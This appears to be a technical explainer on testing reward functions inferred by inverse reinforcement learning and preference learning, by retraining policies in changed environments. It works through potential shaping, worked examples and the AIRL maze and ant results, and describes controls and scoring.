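# Evaluating inferred reward functions by retraining policies in changed environments

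## Inferred rewards, and why matching behaviour does not determine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. In a game, the score serves as the reward. Most other tasks have no score, and writing a reward function by hand is hard. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot pushing a peg into a hole using camera images, a simple task for which engineers must usually learn the reward function from data.

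Reward learning infers a reward function that would explain evidence of what people want, either demonstrations of the task or judgements about which of two attempts is better. Engineers can then train a new agent on the inferred reward, perhaps in an environment where nobody gave a demonstration. One way to test the inferred reward is to freeze it, train a new agent on it in an environment that differs from the one the data came from, and score that agent by the reward the designers intended. An inferred reward can fail this test even if it explains the original data perfectly.

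### The basic terms in a world of three states

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and dynamics P(s' | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s'. It also has a distribution of start states, a reward function R(s, a, s') that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

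An appendix to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) describes an environment with three states, S, A and B. The agent starts at S, where action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B, the only move is back to S. The reward is +1 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B and 0 for leaving S.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

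G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy that always picks a collects rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. Always picking b gives −4.74, and tossing a fair coin at S gives 0 on average. Regret is the return an agent loses by not following the best policy, so it is 9.47 for always picking b and 4.74 for tossing the coin.

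The true reward, R, is the one that generated the data. The learner has no access to it, though in a benchmark the experimenter knows it. The inferred reward, R̂, is the one the learner recovers from the data. The data come from the source environment, and the test takes place in a target environment, which may have different dynamics, layout or start states. A retrained policy is trained from scratch on the frozen R̂ alone.

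### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which an expert's demonstrations would be good behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the expert behaves optimally, and began by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a strict assumption of optimality can leave no interesting reward that fits them. Maximum causal entropy IRL softens the assumption. In this model, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of IRL, the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. The resulting policy picks actions with probability

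π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a'),

where the sum runs over all actions a', and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and carrying on in the same manner, bonuses included. Poor actions become unlikely and never impossible. In a single choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, the demonstrator takes the better option 73% of the time.

The algorithm fits the model by searching for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. In each round, it compares the demonstrations with the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward. In the simplest case, where each transition has its own reward value, the algorithm raises the value for transitions the demonstrator makes more often than the policy and lowers it for those the demonstrator makes less often. The policy trained alongside the reward is called the imitation policy.

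Preference learning replaces demonstrations with comparisons. A person watches two stretches of behaviour, ζ₁ and ζ₂, and picks the better one. The usual model again allows for error: the person picks ζ₂ with probability

exp βG(ζ₂) / (exp βG(ζ₁) + exp βG(ζ₂)),

so close calls produce many mistakes and clear ones few. The number β expresses how reliable the person is.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

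Demonstrations alone cannot determine a unique reward function, however many there are. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it always solves the IRL problem as Ng and Russell first posed it. The maximum-entropy model rules out this solution, because an agent with zero reward everywhere would act at random and most experts do not, but many other solutions remain.

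Some inferred rewards differ from the true reward in states the expert never visits. In the three-state world, an optimal expert never enters B. Its demonstrations fit a reward of −1 for leaving B, but they fit −100 or +0.5 equally well, since going to A is still better. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A under either reward, so nobody notices the error. If A then becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

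Less obviously, rewards can differ on transitions the agent makes all the time and still produce the same behaviour. There are three basic ways to construct such rewards. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. All returns grow or shrink in proportion, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Gleave and Toyer note an exception when training includes the entropy bonus, as many algorithms do in practice. Larger rewards make the bonus count for less, so the agent behaves less randomly. Doubling the rewards in the single choice above raises the probability of the better option from 73% to 88%.

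Potential shaping adds a term that depends on where a transition starts and ends. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and define

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over a run of n steps the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum reduces to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so it does not change the differences in return between policies.

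The cancellation requires two conditions. If runs can end, the potential of the final states must be zero, or the agent would have a reason to prefer one ending to another. The discount γ in the shaping term must also match the environment's discount. If the target environment uses a different discount δ, each state s_t after the initial state s_0 adds δᵗ⁻¹(γ − δ)Φ(s_t) to the return, and the best policy can change.

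Ng, Harada and Russell proved the theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) for a different purpose. Practitioners were adding hints to rewards to speed up training, and some of the hints backfired. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on that paper, recalls an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not penalised for driving away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. With an undiscounted potential, an agent cannot gain extra reward from the shaping by circling, because the gains and losses around any closed loop add up to zero. Potential shaping is also the only additive change that always preserves the optimal policies. As Gleave and colleagues put the result, any other additive change will, for some reward and some dynamics, replace them with entirely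 different ones.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define next-state redistribution as any change to R(s, a, s') that keeps the average over next states the same for each state and action, under the given dynamics. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the true reward is zero in both cases. A reward of +10 for landing in the first room and −10 for landing in the second also averages zero, so an agent that maximises expected return will treat the two reward functions alike. Transitions that cannot happen in the source environment do not affect the average, so redistribution can give them any reward.

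*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Having the same optimal policies is a weaker requirement, so even more reward functions meet it.

How much of this ambiguity remains depends on the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* analyses the ideal case of unlimited data from a source that behaves exactly as the model assumes. The full policy of a maximum-entropy demonstrator determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Recorded runs of that policy determine less, because they contain no information about transitions that the agent cannot reach. Noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour determine the reward on every possible transition. If people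 compare only complete runs from the start, the reward is again ambiguous up to potential shaping, but only shaping that gives all start states the same potential. A labeller who never makes a mistake is less informative than one who errs in the way the model describes, because the error rate depends on how far apart two returns are, while error-free labels show only which is larger.

Even the most informative of these sources does not determine the reward for transitions that are impossible under the original dynamics, and changing the dynamics can make such transitions possible.

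### When a shaped reward survives a change of dynamics

The 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues covers shaping terms on (s, a, s'), which use the next state that actually occurs. It holds under all dynamics because the probabilities P do not appear in the telescoping sum, and Gleave and Toyer prove the same for agents with an entropy bonus. Fu and colleagues warn that a shaped reward may stop producing the right behaviour once the dynamics change. This does not contradict the theorem, because their example uses a reward on (s, a) only.

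A reward on (s, a) does not have the next state among its inputs. It can imitate a shaping term only by filling in the next state that the source dynamics would produce. If T(s, a) denotes that state in a deterministic environment, the inferred reward is

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

The old dynamics T are now part of the reward, and they travel with it to the target.

In the three-state world, Fu and colleagues set γ = 1 to keep the numbers whole, and choose the potentials Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. The true reward for action a at S is 0, and shaping adds Φ(A) − Φ(S) = 1, so the inferred reward R̂ is +1. Action b gets −1 in the same way. The true reward for leaving A is +1, and shaping adds Φ(S) − Φ(A) = −1, so the inferred reward is 0. The inferred reward for leaving B is also 0. R̂ therefore gives each reward one step early, for the action that used to lead to a state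 instead of for leaving that state.

The target environment swaps the two actions, so a leads to B and b leads to A. The table gives the total reward for one round trip from S.

| Round trip | True reward | Inferred reward on (s, a) | Shaped reward on (s, a, s') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: action a, through A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Source: action b, through B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Target: action a, through B | −1 | +1 | −1 |
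| Target: action b, through A | +1 | −1 | +1 |

In the source environment the three columns agree, so no demonstration from there could distinguish the rewards. After the swap, the inferred reward on (s, a) still gives +1 for action a, so a retrained policy always picks a, goes to B, and gets a true reward of −1 each time. The shaped reward on (s, a, s') depends on where the agent arrives, so a policy retrained on it goes to A. With γ = 0.9 and the same potentials, the inferred reward is 0.9 and −0.9 for the two actions, and the returns are finite. The policy retrained on the inferred reward has an expected return of 4.74 under that reward but −4.74 under the true one, while the best policy has a true return of 4.74. Its regret is therefore 9.47, the maximum possible in this environment.

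The damage comes from next-state redistribution. In the source, action a never leads from S to B, so the reward for that transition can take any value. In the undiscounted example, the properly shaped reward sets it to −1, and the reward on (s, a) sets it to +1. Changing one value to the other is a redistribution that has no effect in the source, but the swap makes that transition decisive. The reward on (s, a) is thus a harmless shaping plus a redistribution, and only the redistribution fails after the swap.

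Fu and colleagues state their conclusion more broadly than the example supports. They call a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward under every dynamics in some set, and they offer a theorem that a reward disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the state. The reward in the table's last column is a counterexample, because it depends on s' and passes under any dynamics. The theorem does hold for rewards on (s, a) when the true reward depends only on the state, as it does here. A shaping term that ignores the next state under all dynamics must have the same potential everywhere, so it has no shaping effect. This is the argument for the state-only rewards that their algorithm learns.

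Giving the reward model s' as an input does not make it safe either. The safe column assumes that the learner found the correct value for a transition that never occurred in its data, and Skalse and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* that the data do not guarantee this. For any function L(s, a), there is a reward that differs from the true one only by next-state redistribution in the source environment, but whose average value in the target environment is L(s, a) for every state and action where the dynamics have changed. Demonstrations from the source cannot rule that reward out. The theorem does not predict that a given algorithm will return such a perverse reward. Which of the permitted rewards an algorithm returns depends on its own biases, so an experimenter has to measure how good those biases are.

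### Three things to measure

The easiest way to evaluate an inferred reward is to measure how well it fits the data, either by how probable it makes demonstrations that the learner did not train on or by how often it ranks new pairs of attempts as the labeller did. This does not require knowing the true reward. However, as Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC*, it tests the reward only on the kind of behaviour in the data set, and an agent that optimises the reward will move away from that behaviour.

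In source-environment retraining, the experimenter trains a new policy on the frozen R̂ and scores it by the true reward. This exposes a reward that looks accurate on the data but is wrong in the states an optimised policy reaches. It cannot show whether R̂ has absorbed the source environment's dynamics. In the three-state world, the inferred reward on (s, a) predicts the demonstrations exactly as well as the true reward does, and a policy retrained on it in the source environment goes to A and earns the full 4.74.

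Retraining in a target environment is the only one of the three methods that reveals the fault. Its results are also the hardest to interpret unless the two reward functions are compared directly with a distance. Gleave and colleagues point out that a low score can come from a training algorithm that failed to optimise a good reward, and that a high score holds only for the environment tested. The same faulty reward would have passed if the target environment had moved the start from S to A without changing the two actions.

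## Running the retraining test step by step

Before training anything, the experimenter has to decide what would count as success. An engineer who wants a robot to work in a new building needs the retrained policy to do the task there, while someone trying to explain an observed agent needs the policy to act as that agent would in the new environment. Fu and colleagues mention both purposes (re-optimising a reward in new environments and inferring an agent's intentions). Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the explanatory purpose, on the view that a good account of an expert should predict how the expert would act in unseen circumstances.

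### Doing the task, or doing what the agent does

The engineer measures the retrained policy by its true return, or equivalently its regret. The explainer measures how closely its behaviour matches the observed agent's, for example how often the two policies choose the same action in the states the agent visits. A policy can score perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the two ways round a wall are equally long, and the observed agent always goes left. A retrained policy that goes right has no regret but always predicts the agent's route wrongly. Or suppose the agent always misses a short cut. A retrained policy that takes the short cut earns a higher return than the agent but also predicts its route wrongly.

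The explainer also has to specify whether it is predicting the agent's behavior before or after the agent adapts to the new layout. A trained network that has stopped learning may follow its old route into a new wall, and a copy of its old policy predicts that best. An inferred reward predicts what the agent would do after adapting.

Scoring by true return requires knowing the true reward, which usually means using a benchmark. Measuring agreement requires only a record of the agent's behaviour in the target environment, so an explainer can sometimes run the test on a real agent whose reward nobody knows.

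In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the researchers inferred a reward from an agent that was still learning to reach a goal in a 7-by-7 grid, then trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy followed the same path and earned the same return as the best policy for the true reward. This is weak evidence that the inferred reward explains the learner, because the researchers tested the new policy in the source environment and compared it with an ideal agent rather than with the learner that supplied the data.

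In the benchmark of Villin and colleagues, a perfect result is the same on both yardsticks. Whatever the dynamics, their expert follows the one policy that maximises the return plus an entropy bonus, and they score a retrained policy by how far it falls short of that maximum. A shortfall of zero therefore means that the policy acts as the expert would in every state it can reach, provided the expert fits the model exactly. Most of the experiments below address the engineer's question.

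### From a learned model to a retrained policy

The experimenter first freezes the inferred reward and anything attached to it that would otherwise keep changing. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) rescales the output of its reward networks by running statistics, and in its grid-world experiments it freezes those statistics too. The learner should have no access to the target environment before this point. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) kept the target environment out of the inference stage because a reward partly fitted to it would make the test too easy.

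Next comes the choice of what to export. A preference-learning model usually consists of one reward network, or an average of several, and the experimenter exports all of it. Adversarial methods need more care, because they train the reward inside a classifier that tries to tell the expert's transitions from the imitation policy's. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, the classifier contains the function

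f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is the reward term and h is a learned potential. The experimenter exports g and discards h. Keeping h, which only adds potential shaping, would normally leave the optimal policies unchanged. But h approximates the value of each state in the source, so in a maze with a moved wall it may pull a new policy towards the old route and slow its training.

Exporting the signal that trained the imitation policy would be worse. That signal, f(s, a, s') − log π(a | s), includes the imitation policy's own action probabilities. If adversarial training succeeds completely, the classifier can no longer distinguish the expert from the imitator and the signal is zero everywhere, so a new policy would have nothing to learn from.

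The new policy starts from random weights, with no stored experience and no value estimates from the inference stage. The imitation policy already visits good states, and a reward that only keeps it there may be useless to an untrained policy. Fu and colleagues describe how this happens in adversarial training, where the reward adapts to the current imitation policy and can lose the signal it gave to earlier, less skilled ones. They reduce the problem by mixing in behaviour from the previous 20 rounds of training.

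The first retraining run should take place in the source environment, because if a new policy fails there, a later failure in the target may have nothing to do with the changed environment. Several groups have found rewards that fail at this stage. *f-IRL* (2020) included such a check, in which the researchers trained an agent from scratch to convergence on each inferred reward and divided its true return by the expert's. The source run is necessary but not sufficient, and Fu, Luo and Levine compare source-only evaluation to "testing on your training set" on the project page for their experiment.

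The experimenter then repeats the training in each target environment, changing nothing else, so that every target has its own retrained policy. Villin and colleagues tested on 1,000 sets of dynamics that the learner had not seen and computed a new policy for each. They report the worst result, because an average can hide a target in which the policy fails badly.

Finally, the experimenter scores each policy by its true return. The return under R̂ is also worth recording, but it shows only how well the optimiser maximised R̂. The experimenter should use the true reward only for this scoring. Saving the policy when its true return peaks, for instance, would use information that an engineer with only R̂ doesn't have.

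Chance affects the result both when the learner infers the reward and when a new policy trains on it. McKinney and colleagues covered both sources of variation by inferring ten rewards for each setting in their simulated-robot experiment and training five new policies on each reward, for 50 policies per setting. The 50 results are not independent, because policies trained on the same reward share its faults. Training all 50 policies on one inferred reward would measure the variation from retraining very precisely, but not the variation from inference.

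### Optimiser, budget, entropy bonus and discount

Retraining with the same optimiser and settings as during inference makes the retrained policy comparable with the imitation policy. McKinney and colleagues did this with soft actor-critic, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Using a different optimiser is closer to practice because, as they point out, people may want to reuse a reward with a more powerful algorithm or a different kind of network. It may also be a harsher test. They cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues on hand-written rewards, where more capable agents sometimes collected more of a faulty reward and less of the true one. In small environments, the experimenter can avoid choosing an optimiser by computing the best policy exactly, as Villin and colleagues and McKinney's group did.

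The training budget affects what a low score means. Sapora and colleagues distinguish effective retraining, which eventually produces good behaviour, from efficient retraining, which does so with few interactions. Potential shaping can change the speed of training, so two equivalent rewards can get very different scores on a short budget. In 2024, Sapora's group found that some inferred rewards for simulated walking robots led to much better policies given enough time, but training was slow. They sped it up by searching for a potential to add back to the frozen reward. They chose potentials that made the return under the inferred reward rise fastest, because their method had no access to the true reward.

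A reasonable training length is the point at which a policy trained on the true reward stops improving. Training far beyond that point gives the optimiser more time to find errors in R̂, which is useful if the deployed agent will also train for that long. Reporting the whole curve of true return against training steps is better than reporting only the final return.

The entropy bonus is harder to set. Fu and colleagues gave it a weight of 1.0 in their maze task and 0.1 for their simulated ant. The bonus keeps a new policy exploring and matches the assumption that maximum-entropy methods make when they infer the reward. But a policy trained with it gives up some reward for randomness, and how much it gives up depends on the scale of R̂. An engineer who wants the highest return can phase out the bonus as training ends. Someone who wants to explain the observed agent's behavior should keep the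 weight that the inference assumed, because any other weight produces a policy that is more or less random than that agent.

Rescaling the reward interacts with this choice. McKinney and colleagues shift and scale the inferred reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that the same training settings suit every reward. They state that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that is true only if training doesn't use an entropy bonus of fixed weight. Subtracting a constant also preserves the optimal policy only if all episodes have the same length, since otherwise an agent may gain by ending an episode early or prolonging it.

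The experimenter should also state the discounts used for inference, retraining and scoring separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons, as doctors may when they differ over how soon to take a patient off a ventilator. It shows that if maximum causal entropy IRL assumes the wrong discounts for the experts, either no reward reproduces their policies, or a single reward does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one. A reward can therefore pass in the source environment because its errors make up for a wrong discount, and stating the discounts separately makes such a case visible.

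### Controls

A return of −30 or 130 means nothing by itself. Three further policies, run in the same target, give it a scale.

The oracle policy trains on the true reward, with the same optimiser and budget as the retrained policy. If it also fails, the target environment is too hard or the optimiser too weak, and the retrained policy's failure is no evidence against R̂. The oracle has to train in the target environment because changing the environment can lower the best achievable return. In a separate benchmark by Fu and colleagues, a policy trained on the true reward scored 1,537.9 with an intact ant. With two legs disabled, the oracle scored 315.5. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) provides a similar reference by marking the expert's score with a line beside five trials of each method on comparable maze and ant tasks.

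The oracle, a policy trained on the true reward, can score lower than a policy trained on an inferred reward. Gleave and colleagues averaged nine training runs per reward in a maze with a moved wall. Measured by the true reward, policies trained on it scored −6.59, and policies trained on a reward inferred from preferences scored −5.04. A policy that fully optimised the true reward would score at least as high as any other, so the difference must come from training, perhaps because the inferred reward was easier to optimise.

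A second control is the moved imitator, an imitation policy that the experimenter trains in the source and runs in the target without further training. If it does as well as the retrained policy, doing well in the target didn't require a reward. Villin and colleagues, for example, found that imitation methods kept up with reward learning when every environment in a set revealed the same information about the reward. Sapora and colleagues used behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions from recorded data and never practises in the environment, so it is easier to beat than an imitator that has practised. When the goal is to explain an agent's behaviour, the moved imitator is a serious alternative, since it may predict a fixed agent better than any retrained policy can.

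The random policy shows how much return the target environment gives regardless of behaviour. Gleave and colleagues describe an extreme case, an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same expected return there, so even a worthless reward would pass the test. In locomotion tasks, it is also useful to include a policy that stands still, because random flailing may score below doing nothing. The true reward in McKinney and colleagues' running task, for example, penalises effort.

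### A normalised score for the maze and the ant

With these controls, the experimenter can put different tasks on a common scale:

score = (retrained − moved imitator) / (oracle − moved imitator),

where each term is a true return in the target. A score of 0 means that retraining on R̂ did no better than moving the imitator, and 1 means that it did as well as training on the true reward. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the oracle barely beats the moved imitator, the denominator is close to zero and the score is mostly noise.

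All the numbers come from the 2018 experiment of Fu and colleagues. In their maze task, a point has to get round a wall to a goal, passing on the left in the source and on the right in the target. In their ant task, a simulated four-legged robot runs forwards in the source, and its two front legs are shrunk and disabled in the target. The imitator is trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that learns a policy but no reusable reward. The oracle is trained on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm used throughout both tasks. The table also includes GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method. All returns are means over five runs, and the scores are calculated from them with the formula.

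| Policy in the target | Maze return | Maze score | Ant return | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, AIRL reward on states | −8.82 | 0.98 | 130.3 | 0.51 |
| Retrained, AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −0.06 | −41.4 | 0.05 |
| Retrained, GAN-GCL reward on states | −41.8 | −0.55 | −43.4 | 0.04 |
| Retrained, GAN-GCL reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −0.48 | −44.8 | 0.04 |
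| Moved imitator (GAIL) | −29.9 | 0 | −58.8 | 0 |
| Oracle | −8.45 | 1 | 315.5 | 1 |

In the maze, the policy retrained on the state-only AIRL reward gains 21.08 over the moved imitator, out of a possible 21.45, a ratio of 0.98. On the ant, it gains 189.1 out of a possible 374.3, a ratio of 0.51.

The state-action version fails in both tasks. In the maze, its retrained policy heads for the path that was open in the source, runs into the wall, and does slightly worse than the moved imitator. On the ant, it scores 0.05, slightly better than the moved imitator, but the difference has no practical meaning because neither policy moves the robot forwards.

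Fu and colleagues report that GAN-GCL performed poorly even in the original tasks, so its failure in the target environment is not evidence about transfer. For the same reason, the fact that GAN-GCL doesn't improve when its reward is restricted to states doesn't show that state-only rewards transfer badly.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the state-only AIRL reward as producing "optimal or near-optimal behavior" after the change. That is a fair description of the maze result, where the regret relative to the oracle is 0.37 and an engineer could use the inferred reward in place of the true one with almost no loss. On the ant, the regret is 185.2. The reward transfers there in the sense that the robot moves when the alternatives leave it stuck. It turns round and crawls on its two hind legs, a gait that appears in none of the demonstrations.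 This is a real achievement for an inferred reward, but the score is only about half of what the true reward makes possible with the same optimiser. The score can't show whether the shortfall is due to errors in the reward or to the difficulty of training on it.

Neither number is enough to explain the ant's behaviour. On the project page, Fu and colleagues show the new gait beside the original one and that of a transferred policy. Anyone explaining the behaviour would also need to see how the oracle walks with two legs disabled, which is the best available guess at how the expert would adapt. If the oracle doesn't turn round as the retrained ant does, the inferred reward has led to the wrong prediction, even though it got the robot moving.

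The 2018 table does not report the spread across the five runs, so the gap between 0.98 and 1 may be due to chance. The maze result may also be fragile, since Gleave and colleagues got poor policies from state-only AIRL rewards in the same kind of maze two years later.

More recent figures from Villin and colleagues show how far the score depends on the imitator. They used small random environments with exact solutions and averaged the results over 20 seeds. In one comparison, they gave each method 100 demonstrations, either from a varied set of dynamics or from a single member of that set. The worst-case shortfall over the 1,000 unseen targets, multiplied by 100, was 18.18 for a reward inferred from a single member and 15.05 for a moved clone. The oracle's shortfall is zero by definition, so the reward scores (15.05 − 18.18)/15.05, or −0.21, which means that retraining on it was worse than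 not using a reward at all. A reward inferred from dynamics that the learner chose for itself had a shortfall of 2.93 and scores 0.81 against the same clone. Villin's group also moved a stronger imitator, a single policy trained to cope with varied dynamics. Its shortfall was 4.91, and the same reward scores only 0.40 against it.

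## Choosing what to change in the environment

The choice of target environment determines which errors in an inferred reward a retraining test can find. An error shows up only if it changes what the retrained policy does, and many errors don't affect the policy's behavior in many environments.

The true reward has to stay the same whatever the experimenter changes. Suppose a robot in a maze earns its true reward for reaching a charger. Moving the charger is a fair test if the reward model receives the charger's position as an input. If the model receives only the robot's coordinates, a robot retrained on the inferred reward will go to the charger's old position, and the test shows only that the model lacked an input.

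### Taking away the best outcome

In the three-outcome example from Gleave and colleagues, the inferred reward correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B. If the agent can reliably reach any available outcome, it has a choice in four possible environments, one with all three outcomes and three with two. The true and inferred rewards both lead the agent to A wherever A is available, so only the environment with just B and C distinguishes them. An experimenter could test many layouts and still miss the error if A were reachable in all of them.

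Checking a whole ranking of n outcomes takes n − 1 environments: the original, one without the best outcome, one without the best two, and so on until two remain. Random layouts sometimes remove outcomes by chance. Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 mazes that shared a start and three goals with fixed rewards, and placed the walls at random. The walls block goals in some mazes, and when they block only the best goal, the agent has to choose between the other two.

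Random transitions can expose the error even while A is still reachable. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and two routes lead to A. In the target environment, the left-hand route ends in B instead of A one time in ten, and the right-hand route ends in C instead of A one time in ten. A policy retrained on the inferred reward takes the right-hand route because that reward ranks C above B. This lowers the average true reward by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 when A is unreachable, so variation between training runs could easily hide the difference.

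### Noise, layout, body and start states

Adding noise also makes it possible to test the sizes of the inferred rewards. When the agent picks one outcome and is certain to get it, only the ranking of the outcomes matters. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and the inferred reward has the same ranking but gives B 0.9. If the agent can either take B for certain or gamble on a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, it should gamble, because the expected true reward is 0.6. A policy retrained on the inferred reward takes B instead, because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

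Changing the layout reveals when an inferred reward depends on particular places or routes instead of on what makes them good. Moving the wall in the maze is one such change. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun generated entirely new worlds by scattering coloured objects over a 32-by-32 grid. The true reward was positive in cells that were both within three cells of one colour and within two of another, negative near only the first colour, and zero elsewhere. The other colours were irrelevant, but a learner with few demonstrations could mistake them for the reason the expert went where it did. The researchers tested each inferred reward in the world it came from and in four new ones with the objects in different places, and ran every test eight times. They scored each inferred reward by the regret of the policy that was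 best under it.

The same researchers also simulated a three-lane highway. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible, but never at more than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With one set of inputs, their method did only modestly better than older ones on the original roads but much better on new roads. They concluded that the older methods had found a reasonable reward but expressed it in the wrong features. A test on the original roads alone would have made the methods look nearly equal.

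Changing the agent's body alters the movement that each action produces, so it can reveal that an inferred reward function rewards a particular gait or set of actions. The ant with two disabled legs is an example. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) made milder changes in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, adding random noise to simulated robots' body mass, joint range and motor range, and to ground friction.

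New start states expose errors in parts of the environment that the demonstrations never reached. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) describes a test that compared retrained agents with the teacher on 1,000 new grid-world problems with random initial states. But, as in the three-state world, changing only the start state cannot reveal that a reward incorporates the source dynamics.

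### Changing the discount

A reward can fail under a new discount even if it contains no mistake about the task. Gleave and colleagues define equivalence between rewards in a way that lets the dynamics and start states vary but holds the discount fixed. If the discount changes, the potential shaping terms from successive steps no longer cancel.

The remainder is easy to calculate in a small world from Yao and colleagues. The agent starts with a choice of three actions. The cautious action succeeds 95% of the time and leads straight to the end state, which gives a reward of 10. The middling action succeeds 90% of the time and leads to a halfway state with a reward of 6. The risky action succeeds 60% of the time and leads to a different halfway state with a reward of 7. From either halfway state, the next step leads to the end state. If an action fails, the agent stays where it is and tries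 again. Under the true reward, the cautious action is best for discount factors below about 0.43, the middling action from there to about 0.88, and the risky action above that.

Suppose the source discount is 0.95, and the inferred reward is the true reward plus shaping with a potential of 10 in both halfway states and 0 elsewhere. Entering a halfway state then adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10. At a discount of 0.95, the penalty is worth 9.5 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. At a discount of 0.3, the penalty is worth only 3, so every visit to a halfway state brings a net bonus of 6.5 that is not part of the true reward.

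The table shows what happens as the target discount moves away from 0.95. Losses are shares of the oracle's true return.

| Target discount | Best action | Loss from keeping the risky action | Action chosen after retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Risky | 0% | Risky | 0% |
| 0.85 | Middling | 1% | Middling | 0% |
| 0.60 | Middling | 11% | Middling | 0% |
| 0.30 | Cautious | 29% | Middling | 13% |

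At a discount of 0.3, the bonus for visiting a halfway state is large enough to draw the retrained policy away from the cautious action. An engineer who plans to use the reward at that discount needs to know this. Someone who only wants to test whether the reward captures the task should keep the discount fixed, because changing it would lead them to count harmless shaping as an error.

A wrong discount during inference causes the opposite problem, because a change of dynamics can then expose it. Yao and colleagues show how a reward can compensate. If the expert's discount is γ and the learner assumes γ', the reward

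R'(s') = R(s') + (γ − γ')V(s')

reproduces the expert's policy exactly, where V(s') is the value of state s' to the expert, including the entropy bonus. Arriving in s' is worth R'(s') + γ'V(s') to the learner's model, which equals R(s') + γV(s'), its worth to the expert. But V depends on the source dynamics. If a wall moves, the added term still favours states that used to be valuable, and the retrained policy may follow it even though nobody has changed the discount.

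### How large the change should be

If the change is too small, the old behaviour still works and almost any reward that fits the data will pass. If the moved imitator's true return in the target is close to the oracle's, the target is too easy. In the table, the old action is still best when the discount moves from 0.95 to 0.90. At 0.85 it loses only 1%, which an experimenter using deep reinforcement learning would struggle to detect.

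A target environment can make the moved imitator fail and still not reveal the error in the inferred reward. At a discount of 0.60, the old action loses 11%, but the policy retrained on the shaped reward chooses correctly and passes. The error appears only at larger changes, so testing several sizes of change is better than picking one. Ovinnikov and colleagues plot true return against the size of the physical disturbance. Adding the oracle's returns to such a plot shows where the retrained policy starts to fall behind.

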